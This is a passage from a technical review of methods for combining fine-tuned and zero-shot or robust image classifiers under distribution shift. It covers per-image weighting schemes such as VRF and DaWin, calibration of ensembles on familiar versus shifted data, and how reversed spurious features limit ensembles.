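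VRF does not measure these variances. Zhu and colleagues use an earlier theorem that a classifier's avoidable error is proportional to its variance, then use the ratio of the two models' accuracies in place of the ratio of their errors. This last step is imprecise because the same accuracy ratio can correspond to different error ratios. Accuracies of 80% and 60% have the same ratio as 40% and 30%, but if all the errors are avoidable, the formula gives the better model a weight of 40/60 = 0.67 in the first case and 70/130 = 0.54 in the second. The derivation supports a weight that falls with distance, but not this particular curve.

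Independence is doubtful too, because the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the zero-shot one. If the errors have covariance $C$, the best weight becomes

$$w = \frac{V_{\mathrm{zs}} - C}{V_{\mathrm{ft}} + V_{\mathrm{zs}} - 2C}.$$

In the example above, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors means $C = 0.01$ and $w = 1$, so the zero-shot model adds nothing. When errors are correlated, the best weights are therefore more extreme than the simple formula gives. Zhu and colleagues estimated the covariance on ImageNet and its shifted versions, using the test labels, and found that the best weight on the fine-tuned model still fell as distance grew. This supports the direction of their rule even when the errors are correlated.

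The assumption that errors average to zero is harder to defend under a shift. A fine-tuned model that treats grass as a sign of a cow makes the same mistake on every dog on grass, which is bias rather than variance. If its probabilities are consistently off by 0.3 in one direction, its expected squared error is $0.01 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$, against 0.04 for an unbiased zero-shot model, and the best weight for the fine-tuned model falls from 0.8 to $0.04/0.14 = 0.29$. Zhu and colleagues set bias aside because earlier work had shown how to remove a model's constant preference for some classes, but a shift can create bias that depends on the image. VRF may still correct for some of this bias, since the distance tracks accuracy, which reflects both bias and variance.

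### Results with the same fine-tuned models

Zhu and colleagues compared VRF with output averaging and parameter averaging, whose fixed weights they chose by ID validation accuracy. The ImageNet OOD figures are averages over its five shifted versions.

| CLIP model and test | Zero-shot, OOD | Averaged outputs, OOD | Averaged parameters, OOD | VRF, OOD | Averaged outputs, ID | VRF, ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
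| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 58.4% | 60.2% | 60.6% | **61.8%** | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 48.5% | 50.0% | 50.5% | **52.0%** | 77.3% | 77.6% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | **98.4%** | 96.6% | 97.8% | **98.4%** | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 97.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% | **97.3%** | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| ViT-B/16, Entity-30 | 68.2% | 71.5% | 71.9% | **72.7%** | 97.0% | 97.0% |
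| ViT-B/32, Entity-30 | 66.5% | 66.4% | 68.8% | **69.5%** | 94.4% | 94.5% |

On ImageNet, VRF improves OOD accuracy over averaged outputs by 1.6 points with the larger model and 2.0 with the smaller one, without lowering ID accuracy. The gains on the other two datasets range from 1.2 to 3.1 points. With a better fine-tuned model, produced by training the last layer first and then the whole network, the gain on ImageNet is 1.5 points for both model sizes.

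The improvement is largest on images that look different from the familiar data. For ViT-B/16, it is 2.3 points on sketches and 2.0 on renditions, but only 0.1 on ImageNet-V2. The results are good except on ImageNet-A, where VRF scores 48.4%, above the averaged outputs' 46.8% but below the zero-shot model's 50.1%. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that are difficult to classify, so their distance from the failure set is probably too weak a signal that the fine-tuned model will misclassify them.

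Parameter averaging is still competitive with VRF, and it needs only one network at test time. For ViT-B/16, a fixed weight of 0.6 performs about the same as VRF on both ImageNet and its shifted versions. Equal weights score 1.2 points higher than VRF on the shifted versions and 0.6 points lower on ImageNet.

Training only the last layer removes VRF's extra computation, because both models then share an image encoder. The gain over a fixed average is also smaller. OOD accuracy rises from 57.8% to 58.5%, and ID accuracy falls from 79.9% to 79.8%.

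### Why tuning on familiar data does less harm here

Zhu and colleagues choose $a$ and $b$ by ID validation accuracy, the same criterion that makes a tuned ensemble unreliable, but their results are much less sensitive to the choice. Across the 18 settings they tried, with $a$ from 1.4 to 1.6 and $b$ from 0.5 to 1.0, ID accuracy stayed between 82.1% and 82.3% and OOD accuracy between 61.2% and 62.2%. By contrast, a poorly chosen fixed weight can lower OOD accuracy by several points.

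A weight that depends on an image's distance from the failure set should handle shifts better than a single weight. Suppose that 90% of the validation images are close to the failure set, where the fine-tuned model is better, and 10% are far from it, where the zero-shot model is better. A single weight has to suit the 90%, so if 70% of images are far away after a shift, it is wrong for most of them. A rule based on distance can use the 10% to set the weight for distant images, then apply it to the 70%. This rule relies on the relation between distance and accuracy, which may survive a shift better than the proportions do. On all the shifted versions of ImageNet, the fine-tuned model's accuracy relative to the zero-shot model fell with distance.

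The protection is incomplete because distant ImageNet photos differ from sketches, and the two models' relative accuracy may differ between them. Those 18 settings also don't cover the worst mistakes. A very large $a$ with a small $b$ would put nearly all the weight on the fine-tuned model everywhere, which lowers ID accuracy by only about one point. A builder with a small validation set could avoid this by keeping $a$ within the range of distances found there.

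Much of VRF's benefit seems to come from giving different datasets different average weights, rather than from weighting images within a dataset differently. With the best fixed weight for each of the five shifted test sets, chosen using the test labels, output averaging would reach 62.3%, more than VRF's 61.8%. VRF with $a$ and $b$ chosen for each test set in the same way reaches 62.9%, 0.6 points more than output averaging. Someone who knew which shift to expect would therefore gain little from weighting each image separately.

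### Switching between the models

A simpler approach is to use the fine-tuned model for familiar images and the zero-shot model for the rest. Zhu and colleagues tried this with five standard OOD detectors, setting each one to accept 95% of ID images as familiar. OOD accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 58.4%, and the best detectors only matched the zero-shot model alone. ID accuracy was between 80.8% and 81.5%, about the same as the fine-tuned model's.

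One problem is that these detectors have a different purpose. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) explain in *COOkeD* that OOD detection in this sense looks for images of classes the classifier has never seen. It counts a shifted image of a known class as in-distribution, because the classifier ought to recognise it. A detector that accepts a cartoon lemon as familiar is working as intended, but it sends the cartoon to the model that is worse at cartoons.

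A switch also discards one model's output, which a better detector wouldn't fix. Suppose the zero-shot model gives an unfamiliar picture 45% for orange and 40% for lemon, while the fine-tuned model gives it 80% for lemon. A switch would use only the zero-shot model and choose orange, while an equal average would choose lemon. Zhu and colleagues isolated this effect by keeping the distance to the failure set but replacing the sigmoid with a cutoff, so that each image went entirely to one model. OOD accuracy fell from 61.8% to 58.4%, and ID accuracy from 82.3% to 81.3%.

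Choosing a single model for each image doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that picks the model whose output is less uncertain on each image. Across three sizes of CLIP, its OOD accuracy was within about 0.4 points of that of a soft average based on the same uncertainty, though its ID accuracy was up to 1.1 points lower. This is probably because averaging probabilities already favours the more confident model, so choosing that model outright often gives the same answer. A switch based only on familiarity doesn't use either model's confidence.

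### Weighting by the models' own uncertainty

DaWin (dynamic weight interpolation), the main method of Oh and colleagues, uses this uncertainty to average parameters. It measures uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The weight on the fine-tuned model is

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-H_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)}}{e^{-H_{\mathrm{zs}}(x)} + e^{-H_{\mathrm{ft}}(x)}}.$$

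If the fine-tuned model gives three classes probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% (entropy 0.39) and the zero-shot model gives them 50%, 30% and 20% (entropy 1.03), DaWin weights the fine-tuned model 0.65 and the zero-shot model 0.35. It averages the two models' parameters with these weights and classifies the image with the resulting network.

This formula needs only the image itself, but the default version of DaWin also adjusts every weight using the average entropies over the whole unlabelled test set. To avoid building a new network for each image, it sorts the test images into a few groups with similar weights and builds one network per group. Both steps break the rule against using unlabelled data from the shifted distribution, but neither affects accuracy much. Dropping the adjustment lowered OOD accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points and ID accuracy by 0.2 to 0.4 points, and dropping the grouping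 made almost no difference. A version without either step would comply with the rule, but it would have to build a network for every image.

For ViT-B/16, DaWin without the adjustment scored 83.1% on ImageNet and 66.6% under shift. A parameter average with a single mixing weight tuned on in-distribution data scored 83.5% and 64.2%. These figures aren't comparable with VRF's, because Oh and colleagues started from a better fine-tuned model.

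A control experiment on ViT-B/32 casts doubt on how much the image-specific weights contribute:

| Weight on the fine-tuned model | ImageNet (ID) | Average of five OOD tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every image, chosen by ID validation | 79.1% | 51.0% |
| Random for each image, averaging 0.5 | 77.5% | 54.1% |
| From entropy (DaWin) | 78.7% | 54.4% |

The random weights, which don't depend on the images, account for 3.1 of DaWin's 3.4-point OOD gain, so most of that gain seems to come from putting less weight on the fine-tuned model overall. Entropy mainly improves ID accuracy, which is 1.2 points higher than with random weights. Putting less weight on the fine-tuned model doesn't explain VRF's gain, because the fixed weight it was compared with on ViT-B/16 was already 0.5.

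Entropy is also only as reliable as the models' confidence, so Oh and colleagues calibrate both models by temperature scaling on ID validation data before computing it. Without this step, ID accuracy fell from 78.7% to 76.6%, and OOD accuracy from 54.4% to 54.0%. Even after calibration, entropy can't show which model to trust when both are nearly certain of different classes, because their entropies are almost equal.

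To catch such disagreements in medical images, *T3* (Imam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the weight from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as their predictions move apart. The fine-tuned model gets more weight as disagreement increases. This makes sense only when that model is the better one under shift, as it was in the paper's tests. On corrupted images and new sets of classes, the fine-tuned model averaged 55.0% and the zero-shot model 38.1%. DaWin scored 44.5%, more than ten points below the fine-tuned model, so weighting by entropy can fail badly when the zero-shot model is poor.

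Their method scored 58.05%, but it is unclear how much of this comes from treating images separately. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and they pass it through a sigmoid, so with their usual settings the weight stays between 0.50 and 0.67, apart from a small adjustment when one model is very confident. A second version, which uses one weight for a whole batch of test images, scored 58.17%, but it doesn't meet the limits on data, as the first version does by working on one image at a time.

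Other methods use a per-image weight as one part of a larger system. *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation* gives more weight to the more confident model on each image, but it uses the combined output to keep training on unlabelled test images, which breaks the rule. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) trains a small network to choose the weight from both models' internal features. Its robust model resists tiny, deliberate changes to an image. A builder can create such changes from ID images but can't create an unknown natural shift in advance.

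That work also points out a danger in learning weights from images the models trained on. Its robust classifier correctly classified 93% of attacked training images but only 46% of attacked test images, so a weighting network trained on the attacked training images would rely far too much on that classifier. VRF partly shares this problem because its failure set consists of training images that the fine-tuned model has already learned. However, it sets $a$ and $b$ on images that neither model has trained on.

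## Whether calibration on familiar data survives a shift

An ID-calibrated ensemble gives the more confident model more influence on each image. This works as long as confidence tracks accuracy, but the builder fits both temperatures on ID data, and a shift usually lowers a model's accuracy more than its confidence. If the models' confidence doesn't match their accuracy on OOD images, the equal average may favor the less accurate model.

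The confidences are indeed wrong. Kumar and colleagues report ECE for both models before and after calibration, which gives these averages over their datasets:

| Average ECE | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| ID, before calibration | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| ID, after calibration | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| OOD, before calibration | 18.0% | 7.8% |
| OOD, after calibration | 11.3% | 6.8% |

Calibrating on in-distribution (ID) data reduces the standard model's out-of-distribution (OOD) calibration error by more than a third, but the remaining error is still seven times its ID calibration error. The robust model's OOD calibration error barely changes, and it increases on some tests.

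Comparing a model's average confidence with its accuracy shows whether it is overconfident or underconfident, which ECE doesn't. The next table compares the two on OOD data for six of the seven natural shifts with a real trade-off, using models already calibrated on ID data.

| Test | Standard, confidence | Standard, accuracy | Robust, confidence | Robust, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 76.1% | 60.7% | 77.5% | 63.2% |
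| Landcover | **72.0%** | 55.7% | 66.0% | **60.4%** |
| Cropland | 92.8% | 85.6% | 94.1% | 89.8% |
| iWildCam | 59.1% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 63.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 57.8% | 52.4% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.6% | 40.5% | 53.2% | 48.2% |

The standard model is overconfident on five of the six tests, by 5 to 16 points. Even so, the more accurate model has the higher average confidence on 13 of the 14 tests, including ImageNet-V2, where that model is the standard one.

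Landcover is the exception, because the robust model is 6 points less confident than the standard one but about 5 points more accurate. The ensemble is still about as accurate as the robust model.

An ensemble can still work well despite such a reversal because average confidence includes the inputs on which the models agree, where their relative confidence doesn't affect the ensemble's prediction. Suppose two models agree on 80% of inputs, where the standard model is 75% confident and the robust model is 60% confident. On the other 20%, the standard model is 60% confident and the robust model is 90% confident. Their average confidences are 72% and 66%, the same as on Landcover, yet the ensemble follows the robust model whenever they disagree. The published averages are consistent with this having happened on Landcover but can't confirm it.

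### The test by Lin and colleagues

Lin and colleagues object that a temperature fitted on ID data leaves fine-tuned CLIP overconfident under shift. After they calibrated the model on ImageNet, its confidence there approximately matched its accuracy. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos that earlier networks misclassified, calibration lowered the model's average confidence from over 70%, but it was still over 60% while accuracy was under 40%.

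This may be a second case of the Landcover reversal, with photographs. Zero-shot CLIP gets about 50% of ImageNet-A right, and Lin and colleagues say it is well calibrated, so its average confidence should be near 50%. The fine-tuned model would then be more confident and less accurate than zero-shot CLIP, even after calibration. Kumar and colleagues didn't test on ImageNet-A.

The test supports only part of the objection, because it measures confidence and not the accuracy of Kumar and colleagues' proposed method, which averages the models' outputs after ID calibration. Lin and colleagues' attempt to adapt temperature scaling to parameter averaging left OOD accuracy at 63.0%, but it doesn't test this method either, because it combines the networks' parameters rather than their outputs. The closest evidence is that Zhu and colleagues' uncalibrated output average was about three points less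 accurate on ImageNet-A than the zero-shot model. Calibration would reduce the fine-tuned model's influence there, but nobody has shown whether it would do so enough to close that gap.

Overconfidence after fine-tuning occurs in more than one model. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning CLIP consistently raised both accuracy and calibration error on every test set. It also found that zero-shot CLIP models are not always better calibrated than ordinary classifiers, and that their calibration depends heavily on the source and amount of their pretraining data. Someone combining a standard and a robust model therefore can't assume that the robust model is well calibrated and adjust only the standard model's confidence.

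### Comparable scales instead of correct confidences

The main reply to the objection is that an ensemble only needs the two models' logits to be on a comparable scale, even if their confidences are wrong. When an ensemble adds logits, dividing both models' logits by the same number changes no prediction, so only the ratio of the two temperatures matters. Kumar and colleagues use this fact to prove that their ensemble can be the best combination under a shift that weakens the useful cues for both models equally. Such a shift makes both models overconfident but leaves their relative influence on the ensemble unchanged.

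Unequal overconfidence is different. Take an OOD image of class B, and suppose that the evidence justifies logits of (1, 0) for the standard model and (0, 1.5) for the robust one:

| Logits the models produce | Standard model's confidence in A | Robust model's confidence in B | Summed logits, A and B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The justified ones | 73% | 82% | 1 and 1.5 | B |
| Both twice too large | 88% | 95% | 2 and 3 | B |
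| Standard four times too large, robust twice | 98% | 95% | 4 and 3 | **A** |

In the second row, both models are badly overconfident, but the prediction is still right. It becomes wrong only when the standard model's logits are inflated more than 1.5 times as much as the robust model's.

Lin and colleagues' theory also depends on this condition. In their model of spurious features, where each cue breaks with probability $p$, they prove that a combination loses more than $34p^3/729$ in accuracy when one classifier's logits are more than five times too large relative to the other's. With $p = 0.9$, the loss is more than 3.4 points. Both sides accept that ID calibration doesn't keep either model calibrated under a shift, but they disagree about whether it keeps the two models' logits on comparable scales.

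The reply is weaker for the version of the ensemble that Kumar and colleagues recommend, which averages probabilities. With two classes, averaging probabilities gives the same predictions as adding logits, so a shared change of scale still has no effect, but with more classes it can change the prediction. Suppose the logits for lemon, orange and tennis ball are (2, 1.6, 0) from the robust model and (0, 1.5, 2) from the standard model. Orange is a close second for both, and the average picks it with 36%. If a shift makes both sets of logits three times too large, each model gives most of its probability to its first choice. Orange then falls to 21%, and the average picks tennis ball with 41%. Shared overconfidence can therefore reduce accuracy on tasks with many classes, even when both models' logits grow by the same factor.

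### What the existing results say about relative scale

The 14 tests give some indirect evidence that the models' relative scale matters more than their calibration error. On CivilComments, calibration lowered the OOD calibration error from 30.0% to 23.3% for the standard model and from 9.9% to 6.3% for the robust one, but the ensemble's accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Because the task has only two classes, changing the scale of both models equally couldn't have altered any prediction. Calibration must therefore have changed the balance between the models, apparently towards the standard model, which is far less accurate there.

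The robust model shows the opposite pattern on DomainNet. Its OOD calibration error tripled, from 1.8% to 5.5%, while the standard model's fell from 29.5% to 13.6%. This brought the two models' errors much closer together, and the ensemble gained 7.4 points.

The table of confidences shows a similar pattern. On Entity-30, the standard and robust models are overconfident by 15 and 14 points, yet the ensemble beats the robust model by 1.5 points. The ensemble's smallest leads over the robust model, 0.4 points each, are on Landcover and ImageNet-R. On those two tests, the standard model's excess confidence is 11 and 9 points greater than the robust model's, a larger gap than on the other four. However, six tests are too few to establish a relationship, and on ImageNet-R the standard model is so much less accurate than the robust model that it may have little to add however its confidence is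 scaled.

Relative scale also explains why calibration did not help the ensembles of Wu and Gales, whose members were trained similarly and need nearly the same temperature. Wu and Gales treated ensembles of different architectures as a separate problem, and fitted unequal weights for the members instead of averaging them equally. Combining a standard and a robust model is closer to combining different architectures.

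### Calibrating before or after averaging

A builder could also average the raw outputs first and calibrate the result, which leaves a plain ensemble's predictions unchanged but might give better confidence figures. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared the two orders on eight datasets with realistic shifts:

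- **Everyday and wildlife photos.** Living-17, Entity-30 and iWildCam, plus a version of DomainNet that trains on photos and tests on other kinds of image.
- **Medical images.** Mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from different sources, and tissue slides stained by different procedures.

They trained 420 classifiers, some from scratch and some by fine-tuning large pretrained models such as CLIP. They then formed ensembles of three randomly chosen classifiers and applied temperature scaling either to each member before averaging or once to the average.

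Calibrating the members before averaging them always gave lower calibration error on shifted data, while calibrating the average gave lower error on ID data for five of the eight datasets. Wu and Gales' finding that an average of calibrated models is underconfident probably explains both results, since underconfidence on ID data partly offsets the overconfidence that shift causes. For example, an ensemble might be right on 80% of ID images with a confidence of 75%, and on 65% of shifted images with a confidence of 70%. Raising its confidence on ID images to 80% would correct the underconfidence there, but it would also raise confidence on shifted images, where the ensemble is already overconfident.

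This qualifies the earlier suggestion that a user who needs reliable confidence figures can fit another temperature to the finished average. Doing so should help on ID data but would probably make the figures worse after a shift.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tried adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data. Adding about one texture image for every ten validation images improved calibration under shift for single models on all eight datasets. For ensembles, the extra images often made calibration worse. The researchers therefore recommend ordinary temperature scaling for each member of an ensemble, which is close to what Kumar and colleagues do.

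The study supports calibrating first to make an ensemble's confidence better match its accuracy, but it doesn't isolate how much accuracy the calibration step adds. Its ensembles also combine classifiers at random rather than deliberately pairing a standard model with a robust one.

### When two models drift apart

The strongest challenge to the reply comes from satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) froze 16 image encoders and trained a last layer on each for four classification datasets. They fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

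| Average ECE | Encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images | General-purpose encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no temperature scaling | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| Third level of cloud, no temperature scaling | 40.0% | 24.1% |
| Third level of cloud, temperature from clean images | 40.3% | 25.1% |

Temperature scaling made the error under cloud very slightly worse. The difference between the two groups of encoders is a more serious problem for ensembles. The groups were equally well calibrated on clean images, but under cloud the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images became much more overconfident than the general-purpose encoders. Their accuracy, averaged over the corruptions, was also slightly lower. In an equal average of one encoder from each group, the more overconfident one would tend to have too much influence, and validation on clean images would not reveal this.

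Calibration on clean images barely predicted which encoders would be well calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked all 16 encoders by calibration error on clean images and again under the third level of cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

The results also suggest why models' calibration diverges under a shift. Encoders whose internal features changed less under corruption tended to become more overconfident, perhaps because the inputs to the last layer changed little. This is only a correlation, and one encoder with stable features was among the least overconfident. But a fully fine-tuned model and a frozen one with a new last layer also have different internal features, so their calibration could plausibly diverge in a similar way.

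Severe corruption also made confidence a poorer guide to which predictions were right, and no temperature can fix this. On clean images, discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raises accuracy on the rest. As the corruption grew more severe, this gain shrank towards zero because many wrong predictions had confidence as high as the right ones. Confidence would then give an ensemble little basis for settling disagreements between its models, even if both models' confidences were on the same scale.

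These conditions are harsher than most natural shifts. The third level of cloud cut average accuracy from 84% to 34%, while the standard models in Kumar and colleagues' natural tests fell from 89% to 65%. Lehmann and colleagues also kept every encoder frozen and never averaged two different ones, so their results don't show that a standard and a robust model would come to differ in overconfidence in the same way. They do show that models equally calibrated on familiar data can differ in overconfidence after a shift.

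### The measurement that would decide it

The missing measurement is the relative scale of the two models' logits on OOD data, set against the ensemble's accuracy. A researcher could obtain it from models that already exist. After calibrating both models on ID data, the researcher would use labelled OOD images, purely for evaluation, to fit one further temperature for each model. Call these $\tau_{\mathrm{std}}$ and $\tau_{\mathrm{rob}}$, and their ratio $\rho = \tau_{\mathrm{std}}/\tau_{\mathrm{rob}}$. If $s$ and $r$ are the standard and robust models' logits after ID calibration, correcting both scales would give the combination

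$$\frac{s}{\tau_{\mathrm{std}}} + \frac{r}{\tau_{\mathrm{rob}}} = \frac{1}{\tau_{\mathrm{std}}}\,(s + \rho\, r),$$

whereas the ID-calibrated ensemble that adds logits uses $s + r$. If both temperatures are 3, both models are badly overconfident but $\rho = 1$, and the two combinations make the same predictions. If the temperatures are 3 and 1, the standard model has three times the influence it should have relative to the robust one.

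Repeating this over many pairs of models and many shifts would show how often $\rho$ stays near 1, and how much accuracy the ensemble loses when it doesn't. If the reply to Lin and colleagues is right, the losses will be small wherever $\rho$ is near 1, however high the two calibration errors are. Lin and colleagues' objection would hold if $\rho$ were often well above 1 on natural shifts and the losses were large. For ensembles that average probabilities, the researcher would also have to rescale both models together to measure how much shared overconfidence reduces accuracy when there are many classes.

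The average confidences that Kumar and colleagues published aren't enough to determine $\rho$, because a model's confidence depends on how clear-cut the images are for it as well as on the scale of its logits. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) comes closer by measuring how far a fine-tuned CLIP model's logits have moved from the original model's after each pass through the training data. Late in fine-tuning, the logits kept moving while accuracy improved little, and calibration got worse. The paper's method uses this distance to soften overconfident logits. However, logits can move without growing, so the distance doesn't measure relative scale. The study also examines the fine-tuned model's calibration rather than an ensemble's accuracy.

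## When a misleading feature reverses, and what unlabelled data would add

Putting the two models' outputs on comparable scales is enough only while the standard model's cues still point to the right classes. A shift can also reverse a cue, so that it points to a wrong class. Calibration can't correct this, because dividing logits by a positive temperature can narrow the wrong class's lead but can't reverse it.

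### Missing, suppressed and reversed features

Kumar and colleagues describe three things that can happen to a standard model's spurious features under a shift, and define each by what the two models' logits then mean. As before, $s$ is the standard model's logits and $r$ is the robust model's. The symbols $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\tau$ are positive numbers.

A missing feature, like the sloth bear's mane in the earlier example, doesn't appear in the new images at all. In the idealised version, the standard model then has no preference between the classes, and the robust model's logits are correct except for their scale:

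$$s = 0, \qquad P(y \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha r)_y.$$

A suppressed feature is still informative, but less so than in training. A model trained on satellite images of some countries might recognise farmland by its rectangular fields, which could be less common elsewhere. Formally, multiplying both models' logits by the same number would make them calibrated again:

$$P(y \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}(\tau s)_y, \qquad P(y \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}(\tau r)_y.$$

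If a model's logits for classes A and B are (2, 0), it gives A a probability of 88%. With $\tau = 0.5$, A is correct only 73% of the time.

A reversed feature goes with one class in training and with another after the shift. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background and most pictures of landbirds have land. The test focuses on pictures with the backgrounds swapped. The definition puts a minus sign in front of the standard model's logits:

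$$P(y \mid s) = \mathrm{softmax}(-\beta s)_y, \qquad P(y \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}(\alpha r)_y.$$

With $\beta = 1$, logits of (2, 0) now mean that A is right only 12% of the time.

### What the average does in each case

Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any mixture of missing and suppressed features, adding the two models' logits gives an out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy at least as high as either model's (Proposition 4.2). The error on a mixture is the weighted average of the errors on its parts, so the proof can treat the two cases separately.

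- If the feature is missing, $s + r = r$, so the ensemble makes the same predictions as the robust model. The standard model can only guess.
- If the feature is suppressed, $\tau s$ and $\tau r$ are calibrated, so their sum is the best possible combination, by the same argument as on ID data. That sum is $\tau(s + r)$, which ranks the classes in the same order as $s + r$.

In this theory, the ensemble beats the robust model only where features are suppressed, and ties with it where they are missing. The two did tie on Living-17, the source of the bear example, where both scored 82.2% OOD. But the standard model's logits there were far from zero. It classified 77.7% of the shifted photos correctly, with an average confidence of 89.2%, so it must also have been using other cues.

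For reversed features, Proposition 4.3 shows that the ensemble's accuracy lies between those of the two models. By Bayes' rule, the most probable class after the reversal is the one with the highest value of $\alpha r_y - \beta s_y$. When the ensemble and the robust model pick different classes, the ensemble's class has a lower robust logit, so it must have a higher standard logit. After the reversal, both differences count against the ensemble's class, so it is no more probable than the robust model's class and usually less so. By the same reasoning, when the ensemble disagrees with the standard model, it picks a class at least as probable as the standard model's.

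A picture of a waterbird on land shows what goes wrong:

| | Waterbird | Landbird | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model's logits | 0 | 2 | Landbird |
| Robust model's logits | 1.5 | 0 | Waterbird |
| Sum | 1.5 | 2 | **Landbird** |
| Robust minus standard | 1.5 | −2 | **Waterbird** |

Subtracting the standard model's logits would give the right answer with 97% confidence, against 82% for the robust model alone. A reversed feature is still informative, but only if we know it has reversed. Mixing the models with a weight between 0 and 1 can't use this information, even if the weight varies by image, because using the standard model's output as evidence for the opposite class would require a negative weight. If the weight is fixed, increasing the standard model's share never raises accuracy under a reversal.

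Both propositions assume that the two models' outputs are independent given the label, on both ID and OOD data. They also assume that each class is as common after the shift as before it. Kumar and colleagues warn that if class frequencies change substantially, an ensemble may do worse than the robust model even without a reversed feature. Such a change could easily happen with wildlife cameras, because a species that is rare at one site may be common at the next.

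### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset with four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background type. The OOD score is a model's accuracy on the group it classifies worst. The robust model is trained with group DRO, which directly targets this score.

| | ID accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.3% | 60.4% |
| Plain ensemble | 90.1% | 66.9% |
| ID-calibrated ensemble | 92.9% | 81.1% |
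| Robust model | **93.2%** | **88.1%** |

Proposition 4.3 predicts this order. Calibration moves the ensemble from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way from the standard model to the robust one. It cannot detect the reversal, but it limits the damage by reducing the standard model's overconfidence. After calibration, average confidence on the OOD data was 78.1% for the standard model and 92.5% for the robust model, so the ensemble usually followed the robust model's prediction when the two disagreed.

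The robust model does better on ID data too, so there is no trade-off here for combining the models to resolve. The ensemble also fell between the two models on the text datasets CivilComments and MNLI. On MNLI, the standard model scored 65.5%, the ensemble 73.2% and the robust model 77.4%.

Even Waterbirds doesn't fit the formal definition of a reversal. With two classes, the minus sign implies that the standard model is right less than half the time. But the Waterbirds model is right on at least 60% of the pictures in every group, presumably because it uses the shape of the bird as well as the background. The proposition describes an extreme case, whereas real standard models use both reversed and reliable cues. How much an ensemble loses should depend on the proportion of each, and the theory gives no threshold at which the loss begins.

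### How often features reverse in practice

Researchers have mostly studied this question by comparing the ID and OOD accuracies of many models. If a feature that helps on ID data hurts accuracy after the shift, models that rely on it more should have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. On many benchmarks, however, the models with the highest ID accuracy also have the highest OOD accuracy. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and some have taken it as a sign that harmful spurious features are rare outside artificial datasets.

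Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies compared the wrong models. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks for one to ten passes through Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue slides from several hospitals. For nearly every network, further training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. This inverse pattern disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together using only the models trained for ten passes, as earlier studies had in effect done. They found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

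In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for reversals hidden inside a test set. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which OOD images each one classified correctly. They then searched for a large subset of those images on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation.

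| OOD test set | Images | Subset with an inverse relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Tissue slides, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tissue slides, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Everyday photos from a new collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife photos from a new camera (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
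| Sketches, after training on other styles (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. Anyone who saw only the overall figure would conclude that models that do better on familiar X-rays do better everywhere.

Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another, because a search over so many images could find such a subset by luck. The result also held, more weakly, when the two sets shared no architecture family. The selected images were not simply the hardest ones, since the correlation was close to zero on the images misclassified most often. In the wildlife photos, the selected images tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the rest looked more like the training data, with animals centred in the frame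 in daylight.

However, an inverse relation between ID and OOD accuracy doesn't prove that a feature has reversed. A model that relies on a cue that later goes missing will also do better ID and worse OOD than one that learned something more general. The standard and robust models in Kumar and colleagues' tests on natural shifts show this trade-off, and the ensemble usually beats both. On the tissue slides, all the models were still above chance on the selected images, so no result there meets the strict definition of a reversal.

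Zero-shot models like CLIP didn't show the inverse pattern. Across these models, ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected images correlated positively (0.62 to 1.00), as one would expect if the harmful cues come from training on the ID data. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness, because neither set of images is "familiar" to a model that never trained on the task, and the models may have seen these public datasets during pretraining.

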